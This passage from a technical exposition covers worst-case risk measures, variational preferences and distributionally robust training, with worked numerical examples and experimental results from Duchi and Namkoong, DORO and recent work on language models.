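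max over Q of E_Q[L] − α(Q) + r‖dQ/dP‖_q.

The norm now has a plus sign, so the pessimist gains by moving away from P. The setup is the same as with the agent's opponent, except that someone else, who shares the opponent's aim, now chooses the distribution.

*A note on robust convex risk measures* (Righi and Müller, 2024) gives a simpler formula, which adds to ρ(X) r times the largest L^q norm among the models that attain the maximum for the stated loss. The paper assumes that the risk measure is convex, finite and law-invariant (the capital depends only on the distribution of the loss under P). It also assumes that P has no atoms, so any event can be divided into less likely ones.

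The last two assumptions extend the result to the Wasserstein distance, which compares the distributions of two losses quantile by quantile. A position can be close to X by this distance even if its losses fall in different scenarios. On a space without atoms, we can rearrange such a position so that its larger losses fall in the scenarios where X's losses are larger, and its L^p distance from X then equals the Wasserstein distance. A law-invariant risk measure assigns the rearranged position the same capital, so the worst case is the same over the L^p and Wasserstein balls of the same radius.

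The extremal position has the same form as the agent's worst error, so for p between 1 and ∞ the extra loss is proportional to (dQ/dP)^(q−1).

For example, Conditional Value-at-Risk at the 5% level is the average of the worst 5% of losses, which is 0.975 when losses are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The worst-case model makes these losses 20 times as likely as under P, so its density ratio has an L² norm of √20, or about 4.47. An error radius of 0.01 therefore adds about 0.045 to the capital. The extremal position produces this increase by raising each of the worst 5% of losses by about 0.045.

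The formula is exact in this example because no permitted model has a larger norm than the worst-case model. The same holds for all spectral risk measures, which average the quantiles of the loss with fixed weights that increase with the loss. But for general convex risk measures, the formula gives only a lower bound, because the pessimist may do better with a model that has a slightly lower penalised loss and a larger norm.

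Shortfall risk is a counterexample to Righi and Müller's formula. Its penalty is ε‖dQ/dP‖_q, so an error radius r smaller than ε reduces the tolerance to ε − r. With ε = 0.02 and r = 0.01, the true worst-case capital for evenly spread losses is the threshold for a tolerance of 0.01, which is 0.933. The formula gives 0.894 + 0.01 × 3.54 = 0.929. Their proof wrongly assumes that a certain worst-case model has the smallest norm of any model, but P has a norm of 1, the smallest possible.

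The formula is a good approximation for small errors, and at r = 0.001 both calculations give 0.897. It fails for the exponential loss function, one of Righi and Müller's examples. There, the worst-case capital is infinite for any finite p, but the formula gives a finite amount for any bounded position. The capital is infinite because the opponent can add a loss of M in scenarios with total probability (r/M)^p, and as M increases, e^M grows faster than that probability falls.

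*Robust quasi-convex risk measures and applications* (2026) extends the formula to a wider class of risk measures and presents it as an upper bound. The shortfall example belongs to that class, but its capital of 0.933 exceeds the claimed bound of 0.929.

Exact formulas of this kind exist for more specific problems. *Robustifying Convex Risk Measures* (Wozabal, 2011) derives closed forms, under some conditions, for worst-case portfolio risk over a neighbourhood of a reference distribution. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) treats the Conditional Value-at-Risk of a portfolio whose loss is a weighted sum of uncertain quantities. If their joint distribution can vary within a Wasserstein ball around a reference distribution, the worst case is the value under the reference distribution plus a term that grows with the ball's radius and with a norm of the portfolio weights. With the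 Euclidean norm, dividing the money equally among four assets instead of holding one halves this term, because the norm of the weights falls from 1 to 0.5.

### Variational preferences

Economists arrived at the same mathematical form from a theory of choice. Maccheroni, Marinacci and Rustichini (2006) relaxed the classical axioms of expected utility for a decision maker who doesn't know the right probabilities. As Föllmer and Weber describe the result, such a person ranks positions by

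min over Q of E_Q[u(X)] + c(Q),

where u is a utility function for money and c is a penalty on models. This is −ρ(u(X)) for a convex risk measure ρ with penalty c. The two functions describe different attitudes. If u is concave, the person dislikes known gambles. The minimum over models expresses a dislike of not knowing the probabilities.

*Robust Optimization of Rank-Dependent Models with Uncertain Probabilities* (Jin, Laeven and den Hertog, 2025) describes these "variational preferences" along with two older theories that they include. In the maxmin theory of Gilboa and Schmeidler, the penalty is zero for models in a fixed set and infinite for all others, so the person considers the worst model in the set. In the multiplier preferences of Hansen and Sargent, the penalty is a multiple of the relative entropy from a reference model.

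The norm penalty is another special case, with c(Q) = ε(‖dQ/dP‖_q − 1). Subtracting 1 makes the penalty on P zero and does not affect the ranking. As in the capital calculation, a person with a small ε takes even far-fetched models seriously, while someone with a very large ε nearly trusts P and comes close to maximising expected utility.

The axioms imply that some penalty describes the person's choices, but they give no reason to prefer a norm to relative entropy, or q = 2 to any other exponent, and they do not specify a reference distribution or a radius. In principle, the penalty could be inferred from observed behaviour. The smallest penalty that represents a risk measure is the largest value of E_Q[L] − ρ(X) over all positions, so anyone who knew the capital required for every position could calculate it. That penalty would describe how cautious the supervisor is, but it would not show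 that this degree of caution is right.

A further axiom narrows the choice. If two random losses need the same capital, it seems reasonable to require that same capital when a coin toss decides which of them the bank receives. Shortfall risk meets this condition, because if ℓ(L − m) averages x₀ for both losses, it also averages x₀ for the coin toss. Föllmer and Weber report that shortfall risk measures are the only law-invariant convex risk measures that meet this condition. The condition doesn't determine the loss function, so the norm penalty remains one possibility among many.

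A different condition does pick out relative entropy. It requires −ρ(X) to always be a certainty equivalent, which is the sure amount that someone with a fixed, increasing utility function would value as highly as X. Together with the rule for adding cash, this condition allows only the entropic risk measures and their limiting case, the expected loss. It therefore rules out the norm penalty, but it doesn't determine the strength of the relative entropy penalty.

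Jin and colleagues contrast this approach with robust optimisation, where researchers often build the set of models from data, as a confidence region around the observed frequencies, rather than deriving it from preferences.

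## Training against reweighted data

A predictor with a low average error can still do badly on a small part of its data. Speech recognisers, for instance, often fail on minority accents. Distributionally robust training looks for a predictor that would still do well if the hard examples were more common.

The reference distribution ν is now the training data, in which each of n examples has probability 1/n. A predictor's loss L on an example measures how wrong it is there. Ordinary training picks the predictor with the lowest average loss. Robust training picks the predictor with the lowest average loss after an opponent has reweighted the examples to make that predictor's average as high as possible. An example's weight is its density ratio h, so the weights average 1, and a cap on the norm of h limits how far the opponent can reweight. As with shortfall risk, the opponent chooses the distribution,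 so a tighter cap makes training less cautious.

### The mean plus a multiple of the standard deviation

Suppose that the opponent may use any weights with a chi-squared divergence of at most ρ, and let m be the ordinary mean loss. Since h − 1 averages zero, Hölder's inequality with p = q = 2 gives

E_ν[hL] = m + E_ν[(h − 1)(L − m)] ≤ m + √(ρ · Var(L)).

The two sides are equal when h − 1 is proportional to L − m, which requires the weights

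h = 1 + √(ρ/Var(L)) · (L − m).

The worst mean loss is therefore the ordinary mean plus √ρ standard deviations, as long as none of these weights is negative.

Suppose a predictor has losses of 1, 2, 3 and 4 on four examples, so the mean is 2.5 and the variance is 1.25. With ρ = 0.05, the factor √(ρ/Var(L)) is 0.2, so the worst-case weights are 0.7, 0.9, 1.1 and 1.3, and the reweighted mean is 2.75. A second predictor with a loss of 2.6 on every example has a higher ordinary mean, but its mean stays at 2.6 under any reweighting. Robust training therefore selects the second predictor, although ordinary training would select the first.

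Larger values of ρ push weights to zero:

| Limit ρ | Weights | Worst mean loss | Mean + √(ρ × variance) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.7, 0.9, 1.1, 1.3 | 2.75 | 2.75 |
| 0.56 | 0, 0.67, 1.33, 2 | 3.33 | 3.33 |
| 1 | 0, 0.18, 1.33, 2.49 | 3.58 | 3.62 |
| 2 | 0, 0, 0.59, 3.41 | 3.85 | 4.08 |
| 3 | 0, 0, 0, 4 | 4.00 | 4.44 |

The formula is exact up to ρ = 5/9, where the easiest example's weight reaches zero. For larger ρ, the weights are proportional to (L − t)_+ for some threshold t, the same form as the best distribution under a cap. The formula then overstates the worst-case mean. At ρ = 3 it gives 4.44, although no example has a loss above 4.

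Penalising the standard deviation directly could therefore favour a worse predictor. At ρ = 2, a predictor with a loss of 4 on every example gets a better (lower) score than one with losses of 1, 2, 3 and 4 (4 against 4.08), even though the second has no higher loss on any example. Robust training avoids this problem because its weights are nonnegative, so a higher loss on an example never improves the score.

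### Correcting for sampling error

In *Variance-based regularization with convex objectives*, Duchi and Namkoong (2016) use the limit ρ = 2c/n for a constant c, which shrinks as the data grow. The worst mean is then the training average plus √(2c) standard errors, like the upper end of a confidence interval. If the losses span a range of width M, this formula is exact whenever their variance is at least 2cM²/n, and otherwise it is too high by at most 2cM/n. The worst mean also has a computational advantage because it is convex in the predictor's parameters whenever the loss is, while the mean plus a multiple of the standard deviation can have many local minima, even for simple losses.

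Their main guarantee, for a linear model and losses between 0 and M, is that the robust predictor's true mean loss is at most

the minimum over predictors of (true mean + 2√(2c × variance/n)) + 11cM/n,

with high probability. Here c has to grow roughly with the number of parameters times log n, because the bound must cover every predictor that training might pick. If some predictor has both a nearly optimal mean and a very small variance, the shortfall shrinks almost like 1/n, instead of the usual 1/√n.

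Duchi and Namkoong construct an example in which this matters, though they call it contrived. The task is to estimate the median of a variable that equals 0 with probability 1/√n and is otherwise equally likely to be −1 or 1. They measure each estimate's loss relative to that of the true median, 0, so the true median's relative loss is always zero and has no variance. For large n, ordinary training picks −1 or 1 nearly a third of the time and then loses at least 1/√n, while the robust estimate loses at most a constant times (log n)/n. In more typical problems, the robust estimate has a small extra bias of order √(c/n), which vanishes for linear regression with normally distributed noise.

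One of their experiments predicts whether HIV's protease enzyme cuts a given protein fragment. Of 6,590 fragments, 1,360 are ones it cuts. The table shows averages over 50 random splits of the data:

| Constant c | Limit on χ² | Test error, all | Test error, cut (rare) | Test error, uncut | Logistic loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary) | 0 | 6.4% | 18.8% | 3.2% | 0.17 |
| 100 | 0.03 | 5.9% | 17.0% | 3.0% | 0.18 |
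| 1,000 | 0.3 | 5.9% | 16.3% | 3.2% | 0.19 |
| 10,000 | 3.4 | 5.7% | 14.7% | 3.3% | 0.30 |

The error falls most on the rare class and barely rises on the common one. The logistic loss, which training minimises, gets worse, and Duchi and Namkoong could not explain why the errors fell anyway. In the last row, the limit lets the opponent put all the weight on 23% of the data, a much larger reweighting than sampling error would justify, so the improvement there is better understood as protection for a rare class.

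The same pattern appeared in 804,414 Reuters news articles, where economics was the rarest of four categories. The classifier found 67.6% of the economics articles after ordinary training and 76.8% after robust training with c = 100,000. Of the articles it labelled "economics", the share that were correct fell from 89.0% to 86.6%. With c ten times larger, that share fell to 74.8%.

### How small a group the cap protects

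Duchi and Namkoong's later paper, *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2018), keeps the limit fixed as the data grow. They aim for a predictor that works for every sufficiently large subpopulation, even if nobody has recorded who belongs to which.

Suppose that a group makes up a share α of the data. To put all the weight on it, the opponent needs a density ratio of 1/α inside the group and 0 outside, which has an L^q norm of α^(−1/p). A cap of C therefore allows this for any group with

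α ≥ C^(−p).

The average loss in such a group can't exceed the worst mean. With q = 2, the smallest fully protected share is 1/(1 + ρ). With q = ∞, it is 1/C. The worst mean is then the average loss over the worst 1/C of the data, known as Conditional Value-at-Risk (CVaR).

The exponent also determines how much attention smaller groups get. In the next table, each cap fully protects groups down to a quarter of the data:

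| q | p | Cap C | Most weight on a 1% group | Most weight on a 0.1% group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ∞ | 1 | 4 | 4% | 0.4% |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 18% | 5.6% |
| 1.5 | 3 | 1.59 | 27% | 11% |

A lower q protects small groups better but needs more data, because the opponent can then put a lot of weight on very rare examples that the sample may not contain. For bounded losses, Duchi and Namkoong prove that the shortfall from the best robust predictor shrinks like n^(−1/max(p, 2)), up to a logarithmic factor, and that no method can improve on this rate in general. Halving the shortfall takes four times as much data with q = 2, eight times as much with q = 1.5 and about 2,000 times as much with q = 1.1. These rates are for the hardest cases. If the loss is smooth enough and the best predictor is unique, the usual 1/√n rate returns in large samples.

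Strong protection can move a prediction far from the average. If 90% of people have values around 0 and 10% have values around 10, the average is 1. As the protected share shrinks towards zero, the robust estimate moves to 5, halfway between the groups, without using any information about who belongs to which group.

Duchi and Namkoong also trained classifiers on 60,000 images of digits, mostly handwritten, and tested them on typewritten ones. They used q = 2 with a cap that fully protects groups of about 1% or more:

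| Typewritten share of training data | All digits: ordinary, robust | Digit 9: ordinary, robust | Digit 6: ordinary, robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 17.4%, 16.8% | 30.1%, 26.0% | 35.6%, 38.4% |
| 0.1% | 12.1%, 10.4% | 22.0%, 17.0% | 21.1%, 14.3% |
| 1% | 6.0%, 5.2% | 10.7%, 5.8% | 8.0%, 8.0% |
| 10% | 2.1%, 0.6% | 3.4%, 0.6% | 1.8%, 0.4% |

The error rate on handwritten digits stayed below 1% and rose by at most 0.2 percentage points. In a second task, each classifier made five guesses at a dog's breed from a photograph, choosing among 120 breeds. Robust training raised accuracy on the hardest breed from 3% to 17%, and overall accuracy from 28% to 38%. The theory predicts only the first gain. Duchi and Namkoong suspect that robust training also reduced overfitting, so it is hard to tell how much of the first gain came from protecting hard breeds.

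They consider the choice of exponent and cap the main unsolved problem. One suggestion is to sort the data by the value to be predicted, divide them into five groups, hold back a fifth of each group, and choose the settings that perform best on the worst-performing group. This worked well in simulations, but it protects the right people only if the artificial groups resemble the real ones.

### Outliers and wrong labels

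A mislabelled example usually has a high loss, so robust training gives it extra weight. If 1% of the labels are wrong, reweighting within a χ² limit of 3 can give these examples up to 18% of the weight, the same maximum as for a correctly labelled minority of that size.

In *DORO*, Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021) compared robust training with ordinary training on COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether offenders will reoffend. On the original data, robust training was less accurate, and its accuracy jumped from one pass over the data to the next. Both problems disappeared after they removed the 1,000 worst-fitting of the 5,049 examples. They then flipped 20% of the labels, which made ordinary training slightly worse and robust training much worse.

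Their remedy is to discard a small fraction of each batch, the examples with the highest losses, and apply the worst-case weights to the rest. They also tested it on CelebA, where the task is to recognise blond hair in photographs, and on CivilComments, where it is to detect toxic comments. Each cell below gives the average accuracy and then the accuracy for the worst group:

| Dataset | Ordinary training | χ² training | χ² training with filter |
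|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 69.3%, 68.8% | 67.9%, 67.3% | 69.6%, 69.2% |
| CelebA | 95.0%, 53.9% | 83.9%, 67.8% | 82.2%, 68.3% |
| CivilComments | 92.0%, 64.6% | 90.1%, 65.6% | 90.1%, 67.2% |

The filter clearly helps on COMPAS, but on the other two datasets its effect with χ² training is within the margin of error. With CVaR, the filter raised the worst group's accuracy on CelebA from 66.4% to 72.2%. Robust training helps the worst group there far more than the filter does, but it lowers average accuracy by about 11 points.

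A filter based on loss can't distinguish a wrong label from a rare but genuine case. The smallest group in CelebA is about 0.8% of the data, so a filter that drops 1% could remove the whole group. Zhai and colleagues also chose their final models with a validation set that recorded group membership, and found no satisfactory way to choose without one. *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* had earlier used χ² training because group membership is often not recorded.

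The best setting on CelebA was meant to protect groups of about a quarter of the data, far larger than the real minority. For χ² training, part of the gap comes from a loose formula for the limit, which uses (1/α − 1)² when 1/α − 1 would be enough. As a result, a setting of α = 30% protects groups down to about 16%. But the limit for CVaR is not loose in this way, and its best setting was also much larger than the smallest group, so fully protecting the smallest group does not seem worthwhile on noisy data.

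*Data-Driven DRO and Economic Decision Theory* (2024) found that averaging over possible distributions, a gentler method than taking the worst one, also overweights outliers. The paper adds a similar filter.

### Too much pessimism

The opponent can pick any group of the permitted size, including one that consists only of the predictor's mistakes. Suppose the loss is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise. With an error rate of e, the worst mean is e + √(ρe(1 − e)) until it reaches 1, at e = 1/(1 + ρ). For ρ = 3, an error rate of 4% gives a worst mean of 38%, 5% gives 43%, and 25% or more gives 100%. The worst mean never falls as e rises, so the predictor with the fewest mistakes is still a best choice, and robust training gains nothing over ordinary training. Any benefit for a rare group must come from the smoother loss that training uses in practice.

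According to Zhai and colleagues, *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* (2016) also found robust training less accurate than ordinary training. Duchi and Namkoong accept that their method is conservative, and suspect this is why some of the gains on typewritten digits were small. A designer who knows the groups can restrict the opponent to reweighting whole groups, so the opponent cannot single out the examples the model gets wrong. It would also help to let the opponent change only how common each kind of input is, and not how inputs relate to labels, but Duchi and Namkoong leave this to future work.

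A limit on KL divergence fails with heavy-tailed losses, just as the KL penalty failed with heavy-tailed utilities. Jin, Laeven and colleagues (2024) show in *Constructing Uncertainty Sets for Robust Risk Measures* that when losses are log-normal, the worst-case CVaR is infinite however small the KL limit, but finite under a limit on χ². Every loss in a training sample is finite, so the problem would appear as a worst case that keeps growing as more data are added.

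### Networks that fit every example

Large neural networks can often bring the loss on every training example close to zero. If all the losses are zero, every reweighted average is also zero, so the robust and ordinary training objectives are equal. The network may still do badly on new examples from a rare group, but the training losses no longer show it.

The weights can still affect which solution training reaches, and they matter more if something prevents a perfect fit, such as early stopping or a limit on the size of the parameters. Duchi and Namkoong's experiments used linear classifiers, usually with such a limit. In the HIV experiment, the classifier from ordinary training still misclassified 17% of the rare class in its own training data, which left the opponent many errors to give more weight. These results are therefore weak evidence about networks that can memorise their training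 data.

### Data that the training set lacks

Reweighting can't create examples missing from the training data, just as no finite density ratio covered the trading desk's plan D. As a result, in the first row of the digit experiment, where the training data had no typewritten digits, robust training barely helped overall and did worse on the digit 6.

Transport distances remove this restriction. The Wasserstein-1 distance between two distributions is the smallest average distance the data must move to turn one distribution into the other. An opponent with a transport budget r can move examples to places where the training set has none.

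Li, Diakonikolas and Diakonikolas (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination*, study this opponent for linear models. Suppose that the prediction is w · x for an input x and a vector of coefficients w, and that the loss changes by at most s per unit of prediction. Moving an input by a distance d then changes its loss by at most s‖w‖d. For common losses such as the absolute error, the worst mean is

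ordinary mean + r · s · ‖w‖,

where ‖w‖ is the length of w. With s = 1, ‖w‖ = 2 and r = 0.1, the opponent adds 0.2, whether the losses are all equal or vary widely. The χ² opponent adds nothing when they are equal. Transport thus leads to a familiar penalty on large coefficients, while reweighting leads to a penalty on uneven losses.

When the opponent can move the data by an average distance of r, the worst case is infinite for losses that grow faster than linearly, such as the squared error. The opponent can move a fraction r/D of the data by a distance D, which raises the losses on those points by order D² and the mean loss by order rD, and D has no limit. Duchi and Namkoong add that transport problems are hard to solve except in special cases, whereas the worst weights under a χ² limit are easy to find. Transport also needs a distance that reflects realistic changes, and the pixel distance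 between a handwritten 6 and a typewritten one may not do so.

Li and colleagues chose transport partly because reweighting amplifies outliers. They treat errors in the training data separately from later changes in the population, because training should ignore the errors but prepare for the changes. If someone has corrupted a fraction η of the training data, their algorithm estimates the best worst-case loss to within a constant times √η, provided the clean inputs have bounded variance. Reducing the corrupted share from 4% to 1% would halve this error bound.

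### Large language models

Li and colleagues list uses of robust training in language-model development, including pretraining, fine-tuning and alignment. *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward* (2025) applies a χ² limit to the data used for alignment. At each step, the method finds the worst-case weights for the current batch by searching for a single number. Unlike χ²-Preference Optimization, it reweights the training data rather than the model's answers. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) uses similar weights to focus training on the inputs the model handles worst.

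*Retokenization Reveals the Gap Between Semantics and Behavior* (2026) directly compares different weights. Language models read text in chunks called tokens, and the same text can be split in many ways. The experiment trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which has about three billion parameters, to respond consistently however the text was split, with extra weight on the splits that changed its behaviour most. It compared χ² weights, exponential weights (from a KL limit) and two versions of CVaR, with settings that made the weights about equally concentrated. The χ² version lost the least accuracy on general benchmarks. One version of CVaR was the most robust to unfamiliar inputs in five of eight tests, while the other, which averages the worst few splits, never came first. Each result comes from a single training run of one small model, so the ranking could easily change.

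Reweighting is also harder when training in batches, because weights computed within a batch can't protect a group that is missing from it. A group that makes up 1% of the data is missing from 72% of random batches of 32 examples.
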